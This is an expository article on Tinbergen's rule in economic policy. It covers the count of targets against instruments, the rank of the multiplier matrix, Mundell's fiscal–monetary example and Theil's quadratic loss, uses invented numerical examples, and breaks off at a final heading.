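# Tinbergen's rule on policy targets and instruments as a condition for controlling an economy

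## Targets, instruments and a model of the economy

According to Tinbergen's rule, a government can bring several independent economic outcomes to any values it chooses at once only if it has at least as many independent instruments, such as tax rates or interest rates. Jan Tinbergen (1903–1994), a Dutch economist who had started out in physics, presented the rule in his 1952 book *On the Theory of Economic Policy*. In 1969 he shared the first Nobel Prize in economics with the Norwegian Ragnar Frisch.

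Tinbergen's rule often constrains central banks. Suppose the central bank of a middle-income country wants to bring inflation down to 3 per cent and stop its currency from rising, because exporters lose foreign customers when the currency rises. The bank can raise its policy interest rate, the short-term rate it controls. A higher rate reduces spending and lowers inflation, but it also attracts foreign investors, who buy the currency and push it up. If the bank keeps the rate low to hold the currency down, inflation stays too high.

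In 2012, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) discussed this problem in emerging markets and concluded that the interest rate will not in general hit both targets. It considered a second instrument, buying and selling dollars for local currency, and inferred from central banks' behavior that they believe it works. *Two targets, two instruments* (Ghosh, Ostry and Chamon, 2016) estimated how emerging-market central banks adjust their policies and found that they tend to use both instruments. This is good evidence of what central banks do, but it doesn't settle whether dollar purchases can move the currency separately from the interest rate, as the rule requires. Writing on the Philippines, the IMF gives a related example, the "impossible trinity", in which a country that lets capital cross its borders fairly freely cannot both fix its exchange rate and run an independent monetary policy.

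### Four kinds of variables

The rule applies to a model of an economy, and what counts as a target or an instrument depends on the model. In his Nobel lecture, *The Use of Models*, Tinbergen (1970) described model building as listing the variables, listing the equations that connect them, and then testing the equations against observation. The testing includes estimating the coefficients, which measure how strongly one variable affects another.

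For policy work, Tinbergen sorted the variables into four groups. In *A sketch* (1974), a tribute written after Frisch died, he traced this distinction to Frisch. Targets are the outcomes for which the policymaker wants particular values, such as the inflation rate or the level of employment. Instruments are the quantities the policymaker sets directly. Data are influences that nobody in the model sets, such as world market prices or population growth. The rest are "other" variables, which Tinbergen also called irrelevant. Household spending on imports might be one. It is irrelevant only in that the government has no goal for it. The equations must still include it, because a tax cut may affect employment partly through what households buy.

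A variable's group can depend on who controls it. The exchange rate is a target in the central bank's problem above. In *A Comparative Study of Two Decision Models* (1951), Tinbergen treated it, like tax rates, as a value for the government to set, since governments then fixed their exchange rates by decree. *Problems of planning economic policy* (Tinbergen 1998, a reprint of a 1959 article) counts the level of wages among the means of short-term policy. That made sense in the post-war Netherlands, where the government controlled wages, but in a country where employers and unions settle pay between themselves, the wage level belongs with the "other" variables.

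The same article distinguishes reforms from these adjustable quantities. A government can change a tax rate every year, but it rarely changes the size of the public sector or the whole system of social insurance. Such reforms may alter the model's equations, so they do not fit easily into a count of instruments.

### Turning the problem round

Economists usually use a model to explain or to forecast. They take the instruments and the data as known and solve the equations for the outcomes, such as the level of employment that will result from a given tax rate and given world prices. A government that knows what level of employment it wants has the opposite problem of finding the tax rate that will produce it.

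Tinbergen credited Frisch with drawing attention to these "inverted problems". He later described the inversion as partial, because only the targets and the instruments switch between known and unknown. The data are known in both problems, and the "other" variables are unknown in both.

Tinbergen's rule follows from counting equations and unknowns. His 1936 model of the Dutch economy, the first applied model of a whole national economy, had 22 equations in 31 variables, according to Cornelisse and van Dijk (2006), in *Jan Tinbergen (1903-1994)*. As a rule, 22 equations can determine 22 unknowns, so the other nine variables need values from outside the model. If a government fixes three of the 22 outcomes as targets, only 19 unknowns remain, and the equations will normally contradict one another unless three of the nine outside variables become unknowns too. Those three are the instruments.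 Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, stated generally that the number of equations must equal the number of instruments plus the number of unknown variables that are not targets. These non-target variables are unknown whether or not the government sets targets, so the number of instruments must equal the number of targets. Extra instruments do no harm, because they only give the government a choice of settings.

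Frisch and Tinbergen came to think this way through government work. In 1947 Frisch joined a United Nations sub-commission on employment and economic stability. Dekker (2019), in *Entangled Economists*, a history based on the two men's letters, describes Frisch as frustrated with a one-sided focus on inflation. Frisch responded with internal memoranda on how to combine different policies and presented the most important one in the spring of 1949. The United Nations listed it among the sub-commission's documents as "Price-wage-tax-subsidy policies as instruments in maintaining optimal employment".

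From 1945 to 1955, Tinbergen was the first director of the Central Planning Bureau in The Hague, a new government office that forecast the Dutch economy and advised ministers on it. In the 1930s he had already used models to estimate the effects of a devaluation or a public works programme, but he had treated each policy as a change in the data and worked through a handful of cases. At the Bureau he was increasingly asked which policies would produce a given result. From June 1949 Dutch ministers first agreed on the targets of the annual economic plan, and the Bureau then looked for measures to meet them. According to Dekker (2021), in *Tinbergen's Theory of Economic Policymaking*, both men turned from explaining to deciding because of the positions they now held in the state.

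Most of the credit went to Tinbergen, whose 1952 book was easy to apply and full of practical examples, while Frisch's memorandum had few readers. Frisch disliked fixing target values beforehand, which he considered primitive. He thought a government should find the best outcome by its own preferences. Tinbergen did not dispute this in theory, but he doubted that anyone could get such preferences out of politicians in a reasonable time, whereas a ministry could supply a list of targets.

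### From two equations to a matrix

The central bank's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let *i* be the rise in the interest rate in percentage points, and *f* the amount of dollars the bank buys, in billions. Let *e* be the percentage rise in the value of the local currency, and *p* the inflation rate. The following two equations describe an invented economy, with coefficients that keep the arithmetic easy:

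e = 2i − f + a

p = −0.5i − 0.25e + b

In the exchange-rate equation, each one-point rise in the interest rate lifts the currency by 2 per cent, and each billion dollars the bank buys lowers it by 1 per cent. In the inflation equation, each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point because it reduces spending. Each 1 per cent rise in the currency lowers inflation by another quarter of a point because it makes imports cheaper. The letters *a* and *b* stand for factors the bank does not set, such as foreign interest rates and the price of oil.

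The interest rate thus reaches inflation by two routes, through spending and through the currency. Putting the exchange-rate equation into the inflation equation adds the two together:

p = −i + 0.25f + (b − 0.25a)

Economists get rid of the "other" variables in larger models by the same kind of substitution. They end up with one equation per target, and with nothing on the right-hand side except instruments and outside influences. For the invented economy the effects of the instruments are:

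| Effect on | Interest rate, up 1 point | Dollar purchases, up $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (points) | −1 | +0.25 |
| Value of the currency (per cent) | +2 | −1 |

A table of numbers like this is a matrix, and this one is the multiplier matrix, R. Write y for the list of target values, here inflation and the currency, and u for the list of instrument settings. Write d for the values that the targets would take if the bank left its instruments alone. The whole model then fits in one line:

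y = Ru + d

With N targets and K instruments, R has N rows and K columns. Multiplying R by u means, for each target, multiplying each number in its row by the setting of that column's instrument and adding the results.

Suppose that without any action inflation would be 5 per cent and the currency would not move. The bank wants inflation at 3 per cent and the currency unchanged. If it uses only the interest rate, a rise of 2 points brings inflation to 3 per cent but raises the currency by 4 per cent. Leaving the rate alone keeps the currency steady but leaves inflation at 5 per cent. A rise of 1 point misses both targets. With both instruments, the bank can meet both targets by raising the rate by 4 points and buying $8 billion. Inflation is then 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 per cent, and the currency moves by 8 − 8 = 0.

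The interest rate has to rise twice as far as it did when inflation was the only concern. The dollar purchases hold the currency down, which keeps imports expensive, and the higher interest rate has to offset this. So the bank cannot set the interest rate for the inflation target and the purchases for the currency target separately. How far each instrument must move depends on the multipliers. A researcher writing for CERF (2025), a centre for finance research at Cambridge, fitted a much richer model to data on major currencies, with inflation and output as the targets. In that model, the best use of currency intervention let the central bank stabilise both with little change in its interest rate.

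The Central Planning Bureau published something close to d and R every year. Its annual report gave a forecast, and a separate chapter estimated the effects of changes in taxes, wages, rents, public spending and social insurance. Tinbergen explained that readers could use these figures to work out the consequences of any combination of measures.

### Independence, rank and controllability

Having two instruments helped the central bank because they move the economy in different directions. On a graph with inflation on the horizontal axis and the value of the currency on the vertical axis, the interest rate moves the economy along a line on which the currency gains 2 per cent for every point that inflation falls. Dollar purchases move it along a steeper line, on which the currency loses 4 per cent for every point that inflation rises. The bank can reach any point on the graph by combining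 moves along the two lines. The rank of R is the number of independent directions in which the instruments can move the economy, which here is two.

Suppose instead that spending did not respond to interest rates at all, so that the interest rate affected inflation only through the currency. The interest-rate column of the table would then be −0.5 and +2, which is the dollar-purchase column multiplied by −2. Raising the rate by one point would have the same effect on both targets as selling $2 billion, and any combination of the two would move the economy along the same line. The bank would still have two instruments, but the table's rank would be one, and the bank could no longer choose inflation and the exchange rate separately.

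Targets can also duplicate each other. A government that aims for 5 per cent unemployment and for 95 per cent of the workforce in jobs has set the same target twice.

The central bank wants the economy to be what engineers call controllable, which means that an operator can use the available inputs to bring the system to any chosen state. A shower with a hot tap and a cold tap is controllable, within limits, because the bather can use the two taps to choose both the temperature and the flow. If the boiler fails and both taps run cold, the bather still has two taps but can choose only the flow.

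In *The theory of economic policy*, Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) present Tinbergen's work as a theory of controllability in this sense. They write that there must be at least as many instruments as targets, and that the instruments must be linearly independent, meaning that no instrument's effects can be reproduced by combining the others. In a model without time, like the one above, this property is called static controllability, and it holds when the rank of R equals N. Engineering control theory deals mostly with systems that change over time. Its modern methods date from around 1960, with the work of Rudolf Kalman and others, and economists adopted them for models in which this year's settings also affect next year's outcomes. Acocella and colleagues add that Tinbergen's version requires that the economy not react to the policy itself. This assumption may not hold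 when investors read the central bank's announcements and respond to them.

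## When all fixed targets can be hit at once

Static controllability means that the policymaker can reach every combination of target values. In the equation y = Ru + d, this is possible exactly when the rank of R equals N, the number of targets.

The theorem assumes that the policymaker chooses one value for each target and aims to hit it exactly. It also assumes that every instrument can take any value, although real instruments have limits.

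### Why the rank decides

Let b = y − d be the change that policy has to bring about. To reach the targets, the policymaker must find instrument settings u for which Ru = b. The product Ru is the sum of the columns of R, each multiplied by its instrument's setting, so the policymaker can produce the change b only if some sum of this kind equals b.

If the rank of R is N, then R contains N independent columns, which form a square matrix M. Because its columns are independent, M has an inverse, M⁻¹, which undoes multiplication by M. The policymaker can set the N corresponding instruments to M⁻¹b and leave the rest unchanged. The combined effect is MM⁻¹b = b. This works for any b, so the policymaker can reach every list of target values.

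Now suppose the rank is below N. Then some direction w is at right angles to all the columns. With three targets, for example, the columns would all lie in one plane or on one line. The entries of w are weights, one for each target and not all zero. Because of the right angles, the weighted sum of the targets, w₁y₁ + … + w_N y_N, stays the same whatever values the instruments take. Target values with a different sum therefore cannot be reached. One such list is y = d + w, whose sum is higher by w₁² + … + w_N², which is more than zero. This proves the theorem.

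The counting rule follows because a matrix with K columns has a rank of at most K, so a rank of N requires K to be at least N. Acocella and colleagues add the condition that the instruments be linearly independent, which makes the count sufficient. This condition needs refining when there are more instruments than targets, because the columns cannot then all be independent. It is enough that N of them are.

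Every group of targets must also be affected by at least as many instruments as there are targets in the group. If a government has four targets and four instruments, but three of the targets respond only to the same two instruments, it cannot choose the values of all three independently. The other two instruments affect only the fourth target, which needs just one.

### No solution, one or many

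The number of solutions depends on K as well as on the rank. If K equals N and the rank is full, M is the whole of R, and the only solution is u = R⁻¹(y − d). If K is larger than N and the rank is N, the policymaker can choose K − N of the settings freely and solve for the others.

With fewer instruments than targets, the rank cannot reach N. With one instrument and two targets, for example, the reachable points form a line on a graph of the two targets, and a government that picks its target values without regard to that line will almost certainly pick a point off it. A particular list of target values is still reachable if it agrees with the value of every weighted sum of the targets that the instruments cannot change.

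| | Rank of R equals N | Rank of R is below N |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer instruments than targets | Cannot happen | Usually no solution; otherwise one or many |
| As many instruments as targets | One solution | Usually no solution; otherwise many |
| More instruments than targets | Many solutions | Usually no solution; otherwise many |

An extra target adds an equation without adding an unknown, and too many equations contradict one another, so the policy is inconsistent. An extra instrument adds an unknown, and too few equations leave the settings open, so the policy is indeterminate. In the abstract of his 1952 article, Tinbergen reverses these labels, calling a policy inconsistent when there are too few equations and indeterminate when there are too many. This is probably a slip, because he recommends specifying the target more exactly when the policy is indeterminate, which only makes sense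 if there are too few equations.

Preston (1972) gives a version of the theorem that looks stricter than it is. His doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, first states the general result that a solution exists for every list of targets when the matrix has rank N. It then defines static controllability by a matrix that has rank N and is also square, which would exclude a government with more instruments than targets. Preston could require a square matrix because he had already set such governments aside and was studying only economies with no more instruments than targets. He also merges dependent instruments before he counts them, such as a tax and a subsidy with proportional effects, so the count equals the rank.

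Preston's matrix also differs slightly from R. In his initial equations, the targets still affect one another, and his condition applies to the matrix of the instruments' direct effects. Solving the equations for the targets turns that matrix into R without changing its rank, so the two conditions are equivalent.

All of this concerns a single period. *Hopf Bifurcation from new-Keynesian Taylor rule to Ramsey Optimal Policy* (2020) points out that once a model includes time, one instrument and its value in the previous period can control two targets in two periods.

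### Unemployment and a payments deficit

Robert Mundell's *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962) describes a classic case with two targets. In it, a country does not want to change its exchange rate or restrict trade. Its first target is internal balance, which means that demand for its output equals what it can produce at full employment. Its second is external balance, which means that payments to and from other countries match, counting both trade and capital flows, so that the central bank neither gains nor loses foreign reserves. The instruments are the government's budget surplus and the interest rate.

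Let s be the change in the budget surplus, in per cent of national income, and r the change in the interest rate, in percentage points. Let y₁ be the resulting change in demand and y₂ the improvement in the external balance, both also in per cent of national income. With invented coefficients, the model is:

y₁ = −s − 0.5r

y₂ = 0.3s + (0.15 + k)r

A rise of 1 in the surplus reduces demand by 1, and a one-point rise in the interest rate reduces it by 0.5. People buy fewer imports as a result, and the external balance improves by 0.3 for each 1 that demand falls. This accounts for the 0.3 and the 0.15 in the second equation. The remaining coefficient, k, is the amount of foreign capital that a one-point rise in the interest rate attracts.

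Because both instruments affect imports only through demand, the second equation simplifies to y₂ = −0.3y₁ + kr. Solving for the instruments gives:

r = (y₂ + 0.3y₁) / k

s = −y₁ − 0.5r

Suppose the country has unemployment and a payments deficit, and wants to raise demand by 2 and improve the external balance by 1. The extra demand will draw in imports and worsen the external balance by 0.6, so capital inflows have to supply 1.6. If k is 0.5, the interest rate must rise by 3.2 points. The higher rate lowers demand by 1.6, so the government has to reduce its surplus by 3.6 to raise demand by 2 overall. Mundell likewise advised such a country to tighten credit while cutting taxes or spending more.

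If capital does not respond to interest rates, k is zero and the formula for r has no solution. The model reduces to y₂ = −0.3y₁, so anything that raises demand worsens the external balance. With the proof's weights of 0.3 and 1, the sum 0.3y₁ + y₂ is always zero, but the country's targets require it to be 1.6. If the country instead wanted to raise demand by 2 and let the external balance worsen by 0.6, infinitely many combinations of s and r would work, since only their combined effect on demand would matter.

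Mundell drew this as two lines on a graph of the two instruments. One line joins the settings that give internal balance, the other joins those that give external balance, and the solution is where they cross. In the example, the internal line has a slope of −0.5 and the external line has a slope of −0.5 − k/0.3. If k is zero, the lines are parallel and meet only if they coincide. Mundell showed that the external line is steeper if capital is "even slightly mobile", and that the difference in slope grows when capital is more mobile or when people spend less of their income on imports. The difference in the example, k/0.3, grows in both cases.

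He read Tinbergen's principle as covering only whether a solution exists and where it lies. A government that adjusts its policies step by step may or may not reach that solution, depending on which instrument it uses for which target.

### Instruments that are nearly dependent

"Even slightly mobile" is enough for the theorem, since any k other than zero gives R a rank of two. In practice, a finance ministry needs more mobility than that. If k is 0.05 instead of 0.5, hitting the same two targets requires an interest rate 32 points higher and a budget surplus lower by 18 per cent of national income.

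| Response of capital flows (k) | Change in interest rate (points) | Change in budget surplus (% of national income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| 0.05 | +32 | −18 |
| 0 | no solution | no solution |

The two policies almost cancel out in their effect on demand. The higher interest rate takes 16 out and the lower surplus puts 18 back, to attract capital worth only 1.6 per cent of national income. No government would try this, and the model's predictions would be unreliable if one did, because economists estimate coefficients like these from changes of a few points, not from rises of 32.

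Small errors also do more damage when k is small. Suppose the government overestimates k by 0.01. If it believes k is 0.5, the external balance improves by 0.97 instead of 1. If it believes k is 0.05, the improvement is only 0.68.

The rank of R does not show this, because it stays at two until k reaches zero, when it drops to one. The smallest singular value of R measures how close the matrix is to losing rank. If the instruments are plotted on one graph and the targets on another, it is the shortest straight-line distance the economy can move on the second graph when the instruments move one unit in a straight line on the first. It is about 0.39 when k is 0.5, about 0.04 when k is 0.05, and zero when k is zero. The figure changes with the units of measurement, so it is better for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing countries.

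The choice of fiscal measure can help a country reach both targets. Mundell noted that his argument about the slopes applies to income tax changes, which affect spending on home and foreign goods about evenly. If the government instead changes its own spending on home goods, the lines move further apart. Suppose this measure affects the external balance by 0.1 for each 1 of demand, compared with 0.3 for the income tax. The country can then reach both targets even if k is zero, although it needs an interest rate 12 points higher and a surplus 8 lower. Counting "fiscal policy" as one instrument may therefore mean overlooking a usable combination.

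### Limits on how far instruments can move

A real government can move its instruments only within limits. It cannot borrow unlimited sums, and employers in most rich countries find it very hard to cut money wages. When every instrument is limited, some target values are out of reach even if R has full rank, so the practical question is how wide a range of values the government can reach.

Suppose the country in the example can change its surplus and its interest rate by at most 5 in either direction. On a graph of the two instruments, the allowed settings fill a square with an area of 100. Multiplying by R turns the square into a parallelogram of reachable target values with an area of 100 times k. The area is 50 when k is 0.5 and 5 when k is 0.05, and when k is zero the parallelogram collapses into a line.

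If the country raises demand by 2 and uses the interest rate to its limit, it can improve the external balance by up to 1.9 when k is 0.5. When k is 0.05, it can at best limit the deterioration to 0.35. The rank is two in both cases, but in the second the government has little more control than it would with one instrument.

This is why spare instruments are useful. Suppose the country drops its objection to changing the exchange rate, and each 1 per cent devaluation raises demand by 0.2 and improves the external balance by 0.34. It can then reach both targets by devaluing by 4 per cent and reducing the surplus by 1.2, with no change in the interest rate, whatever the value of k. The third instrument also gives the country a choice of combinations. If k is 0.5, for example, it could instead devalue by 2 per cent, raise the interest rate by 1.6 points and reduce the surplus by 2.4.

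A central bank cannot push the interest rate far below zero, because savers can hold cash, which pays no interest, but it can still raise the rate. This lower bound would not matter for the country with unemployment and a payments deficit, which needs a higher rate. It can stop a country with unemployment and a payments surplus from hitting both targets. Suppose such a country wants to raise demand by 2 and reduce its external balance by 1, with k at 0.5. It would need to cut the interest rate by 0.8 points and the budget surplus by 1.6. If the rate cannot fall, the government can still raise demand by 2 by cutting the surplus by 2, but the external balance then falls by only 0.6.

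At that point the interest rate is constant, and the country has one working instrument for two targets. It must find another instrument or give up a target. Raising the value of its currency by 1 per cent and cutting the budget surplus by 2.2 would hit both targets.

Switzerland has such a replacement. In its *Monetary policy assessment of 24 September 2026*, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) left its policy rate at 0 per cent and said it was willing to act in the foreign exchange market as necessary. Inflation had risen to 0.8 per cent in August, mainly because of oil prices, and the bank considered its policy appropriate, so it was not looking to cut. If it needed to loosen policy later, it would have little room to lower the interest rate, though it could go below zero, since banks already earn 0.25 percentage points less than the policy rate on deposits above a certain threshold.

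Currency intervention is limited in the opposite direction. The SNB can create francs to buy dollars and euros, which holds the franc down, but to hold the franc up it has to sell reserves, which can run out. The two instruments therefore complement each other near the lower bound in a way that the multiplier matrix does not show.

### Instruments that work through the same channel

In his lecture *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, James Tobin (1990) applied the rule to fiscal and monetary policy and argued that the two together cannot achieve full employment and stable prices in the short run. The two instruments are collinear with respect to those goals, which means that their columns in R are proportional.

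The argument is easy to write down. Suppose that both policies act on employment and inflation only through total demand. Let employment rise by a for each unit of demand, and inflation by c. With the demand effects from the example above, the matrix is:

| Effect on | Budget surplus, up 1 | Interest rate, up 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −a | −0.5a |
| Inflation | −c | −0.5c |

The interest-rate column is half the budget column, so the matrix has rank one. The government can have more employment with more inflation, or less of both. Adding any number of taxes or spending programmes that also work only through demand would not help, because each would add another column proportional to the first two. A different kind of instrument might help, such as the direct wage controls the Netherlands had after the war, because it could change inflation at a given level of demand.

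Tobin allowed one exception. Fiscal and monetary policy affect the exchange rate differently, and the exchange rate affects import prices. He judged this effect small and transient, which makes it comparable to a k of 0.05. The rank may formally be two, but a government relying on the difference would have to push its two policies hard in opposite directions, and the benefit would fade.

He did not conclude that the second instrument is useless, because the mix of the two policies has important effects on how a country divides its output between investment and consumption. Suppose that each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers investment by 0.4 per cent of national income and that the budget surplus has no direct effect on investment. A government that wants to raise investment by 1 per cent of national income without changing demand can lower the interest rate by 2.5 points and raise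 its surplus by 1.25. Whether two instruments are independent therefore depends on the targets, since the rank is two for demand and investment but one for employment and inflation.

The answer also depends on the time period. In *Discussion*, a comment on a conference paper by the economist Alan Blinder, Poole (1982) argued that in the long run monetary policy affects nominal quantities, such as the price level, while fiscal policy affects real ones, such as investment and growth. If that is right, the long-run columns cannot be proportional, because the monetary column has a zero or near-zero entry where the fiscal column does not. This is compatible with Tobin's argument, which is about the short run. Poole's argument is of little help to a government facing high unemployment and high inflation this year, and he seriously doubted that governments could smooth out booms and recessions at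 all.

Poole also disagreed with Blinder's remark that the real world seems short of instruments. He wrote that the trouble is "too many objectives rather than too few instruments". The theorem cannot settle this dispute, because it depends only on how the number of targets compares with the rank. Blinder had pointed out that fiscal policy includes many separate taxes and subsidies, and Poole was willing to count regulations as well. For Tobin's problem, though, the number of instruments matters less than whether any of them affects prices other than through demand.

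### Targets that are tied together

The rank can also fall below N because the targets cannot move independently. Any matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns. When k was zero in Mundell's case, both were true: the two instruments had proportional effects, and the two targets always moved in a fixed ratio.

In the earlier case, a devaluation broke the fixed ratio because it raised demand and improved the external balance at the same time. But no instrument can separate targets that are tied together by arithmetic. For example, a government can freely choose only two of its targets for tax revenue, spending and the deficit, because the deficit is the difference between the other two. If it sets three figures that do not add up, new taxes cannot make it hit all three.

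The same thing happens among countries. One country's payments surplus is another's deficit, so the balances of all countries must sum to zero. If every government wants a surplus, they cannot all succeed, however many instruments each has. If their target balances sum to zero, one target is redundant, because once all the other countries have reached theirs, the last country reaches its own without acting.

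## Choosing among targets when instruments are too few

A government that does not meet the rank condition will usually miss at least one target, but it still has to choose a setting for each instrument. Henri Theil (1924–2000), a Dutch econometrician, worked out how it might choose. Theil (1990) recalled in *Econometric Research in the Early 1950s* that he did most of this research at the Central Planning Bureau between 1952 and 1955, while Tinbergen was its director.

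Theil asked how small a government can make its total deviation from its targets, rather than whether it can hit them, as Tinbergen had. Acocella and colleagues list four difficulties that Theil saw in Tinbergen's scheme: the data are uncertain, the model is uncertain, other decision-makers may act unexpectedly, and somebody has to choose the target values. Theil's policymaker still names a desired value for each target but aims only to get close to it, so a best policy exists even when there are fewer instruments than targets. This brought Theil close to Frisch's view.

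### The quadratic loss function

To add up misses on different targets, the policymaker needs a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each miss is. Theil squared the misses. In an example from Theil's (1965) *Decision rules and simulation techniques in development programming*, a planner wants consumption per head to grow by 10 per cent. Growth of 5 per cent gives a loss of 25, and growth of 4 per cent gives a loss of 36, so each further point of shortfall adds more to the loss than the one before. The policymaker also multiplies each squared miss by a weight chosen for that target.

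Take the country with unemployment and a payments deficit, which wants to raise demand by 2 and improve its external balance by 1. Its loss is:

L = q₁(y₁ − 2)² + q₂(y₂ − 1)²

Suppose that it cannot move its interest rate and has only the budget surplus, s, to work with. Each 1 on the surplus lowers demand by 1 and improves the external balance by 0.3. With both weights equal to 1, the loss becomes:

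L = (−s − 2)² + (0.3s − 1)² = 1.09s² + 3.4s + 5

This is lowest where its slope, 2.18s + 3.4, is zero, which gives s = −1.56. Demand then rises by 1.56 instead of 2, and the external balance worsens by 0.47 instead of improving by 1.

The government could have hit the demand target exactly by cutting the surplus by 2. Closing the last 0.44 of the demand gap would have reduced the loss by 0.19, but it would have widened the miss on the external balance from 1.47 to 1.6, adding 0.40 to the loss. On a graph of the two targets, the best setting gives the point on the line of reachable outcomes closest to the desired values.

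### The general solution

Let y* be the list of desired values, so that the required change b is y* − d. Let Q be a square table with the targets' weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let C be a similar table of costs for moving the instruments. The loss is:

L = (Ru − b)ᵀQ(Ru − b) + uᵀCu

The raised T turns a table's rows into columns, so the first term is the weighted sum of squared misses and the second is the weighted sum of squared instrument changes. At the best setting, a small change in any instrument leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the slopes to zero gives:

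RᵀQ(Ru − b) + Cu = 0, so u = (RᵀQR + C)⁻¹RᵀQb

The inverse exists if every instrument carries a penalty, or if the columns of R are independent. Because the misses are squared, the policymaker again solves a set of linear equations, as in Tinbergen's problem. *The algebraic structure of flexible objective problems* (2011) is mainly about this correspondence.

Tinbergen's solution is the special case in which moving the instruments carries no penalty (C = 0) and R has rank N. The condition becomes RᵀQ(Ru − b) = 0, which means the list of weighted misses, Q(Ru − b), must be at right angles to every column of R. Because R has rank N, only a list of zeros satisfies this. If every target has a positive weight, all the misses are then zero and Ru = b. The weights have no effect on the outcome because the government can hit every target at once.

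This changes if the loss function also penalizes changes in the instruments. Suppose the country can set its interest rate again, and k, the response of capital flows, is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1 times the square of each instrument change, the best policy is to raise the rate by 1.75 points and cut the surplus by 2.45, instead of the 3.2 and 3.6 that would hit both targets. Demand then rises by 1.58 and the external balance improves by 0.40, so the government misses both targets even though the rank is full.

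Under the same costs, the best policy is sensible even when the instruments are nearly dependent. When k is 0.05, it leaves the interest rate unchanged and cuts the surplus by 1.43, instead of raising the rate by 32 points as before.

Economists disagree about what such costs represent. Politicians may dislike tax changes for their own sake, but Acocella and colleagues relay a warning that instruments may appear in the loss function partly because it is badly specified. For example, a finance minister who resists a 32-point rise is probably worried about bankruptcies, which the loss function omits as a target.

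### Weights as a political choice

When the rank is too low, the weights decide the outcome. With fiscal policy alone and the weight on demand held at 1, the country's best policies are:

| Weight on external balance | Change in surplus | Change in demand | Change in external balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | +2.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −1.56 | +1.56 | −0.47 |
| 5 | −0.34 | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| 20 | +1.43 | −1.43 | +0.43 |
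| External balance only | +3.33 | −3.33 | +1.00 |

All five outcomes lie on the line y₂ = −0.3y₁. If the weight on the external balance is above about 6.7, a government facing unemployment tightens its budget and makes unemployment worse. The economist can work out the line, but which point to choose depends on how much the government minds unemployment compared with losing reserves, so the model gives no grounds for calling the tightening a mistake.

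The economist can still rule out some policies. Cutting the surplus by 3 would raise demand by 3 and worsen the external balance by 0.9. Both results are further from the desired values than those in the first row of the table, so no positive weights on the two targets could justify the cut.

The size of a weight also depends on the units in which its target is measured. If the government measured the external balance in tenths of a per cent of national income, the weight would have to be one hundredth as large to express the same preferences. A weight of 1 on each target therefore isn't neutral.

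### Certainty equivalence

So far the government has known d, the values the targets would take without its intervention. In reality it has a forecast. Suppose the true values are d plus a random shock, e, that averages zero. When the squared misses are averaged over all possible shocks, the average loss is:

average L = (loss if e were zero) + (average of eᵀQe)

The second term does not contain u, so uncertainty raises the average loss without changing the setting that minimizes it. If a swing in exports is equally likely to add 1 to the country's external balance or take 1 away, the average loss rises from 2.35 to 3.35, but the best change in the surplus is still −1.56. Economists call this result certainty equivalence, because the policymaker can act as if the forecast were certain.

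The result requires a linear model, a quadratic loss and a policymaker who minimizes the average loss. The shocks must be additive and unaffected by the instruments. The policymaker must also know the multipliers in R, since uncertainty about them can change the best setting.

Theil applied a version of this result to decisions over many years, crediting the American economist Herbert Simon with the first proof. His planner chooses a savings rate each year without knowing how fast the population will grow. In principle, the planner should work out a complete strategy, with a decision for every piece of news that might arrive. Under the assumptions above, the planner only needs to replace the unknown growth rates with their expected values, solve the problem as if they were certain, and carry out the first year's decision, then repeat the calculation a year later with new figures. When the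 economist Wassily Leontief questioned him, Theil replied that the shortcut is specific to quadratic preferences and linear constraints. In general, a planner who ignores later decisions may get even the first one wrong.

This large saving in effort helps explain why economists kept using the quadratic loss. Acocella and colleagues quote an influential 1999 article on monetary policy in which Richard Clarida and co-authors placed their method in the tradition of Tinbergen and Theil because it combined a quadratic loss with linear constraints and led to a certainty-equivalent rule.

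### Looking for a government's weights

Someone still has to supply the weights. To get them, Frisch said in a lecture published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the econometrician should first sketch a preference function from general knowledge of the country's politics, then improve it by interviewing the politicians.

Dutch economists tried several ways of choosing among targets. *An exercise in welfare economics (II)* (Meulendijks, 1987) reviews an experiment in which van Eijk and Sandee looked for the best Dutch policy for 1957. They used a linear preference function, in which a point of one target is always worth the same amount of another, and took the rates of exchange from "imaginary" interviews. Constant rates are implausible over a wide range, so van Eijk and Sandee drew up different functions for different economic situations. The experiment showed that the calculation was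 feasible, but it could not show what Dutch ministers wanted because no one had interviewed them.

In a 1977 inquiry, seven parties holding 145 of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house rated 16 economic programmes from 0 to 100. Each programme gave values for unemployment, inflation, labour's share of national income, competitiveness and the size of the public sector. Merkies and Nijman (1981), in *The Measurement of Quadratic Preference Functions with Small Samples*, fitted a quadratic function to each party's ratings. Because a full quadratic function of five variables has 20 coefficients besides its constant, too many to estimate from 16 ratings, they dropped the ten that link one variable to another. They also used the programme each party called ideal as extra information about where its function should peak.

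The results were weak. The function for D66, a small centrist party, implied that the party liked unemployment, although the estimate was too imprecise to take seriously. Merkies and Nijman thought their functions had some value only for the Christian Democrats and the Liberals. The parties' comments partly explain this. One party answered "revolution" instead of giving a number. The Progressive Radicals said they would very much like some of the programmes with low unemployment and inflation, but gave them low ratings because they feared damage to the environment, which was not among the five variables.

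Other economists estimated the weights governments gave their targets from the policies they had chosen, assuming that each government chose the best policy by its own standards. In the example, an economist who sees the surplus fall by 1.56 and knows the desired values can work out that the weights were equal. But if the government wanted the external balance to improve by 1 and the economist wrongly believes it wanted no change, the same observation implies a weight of about 3.1 on that target. The method cannot separate how much a government cares about a target from the value it wants that target to reach.

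With several targets and only one year of data, a government's preference function has more unknown weights than there are equations to determine them. Meulendijks describes how the Dutch economist Peter Nijkamp ran into this problem with American data for 1933. Nijkamp obtained fifteen preference functions, in which the weights on the same targets and instruments varied widely. Using more years of data did not help much, and it required him to assume that the government's preferences had stayed the same. Work on estimating policymakers' preferences continues in studies such as *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025), which points out that quadratic loss functions cause problems when the model of the economy is nonlinear.

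### Objections to the loss function

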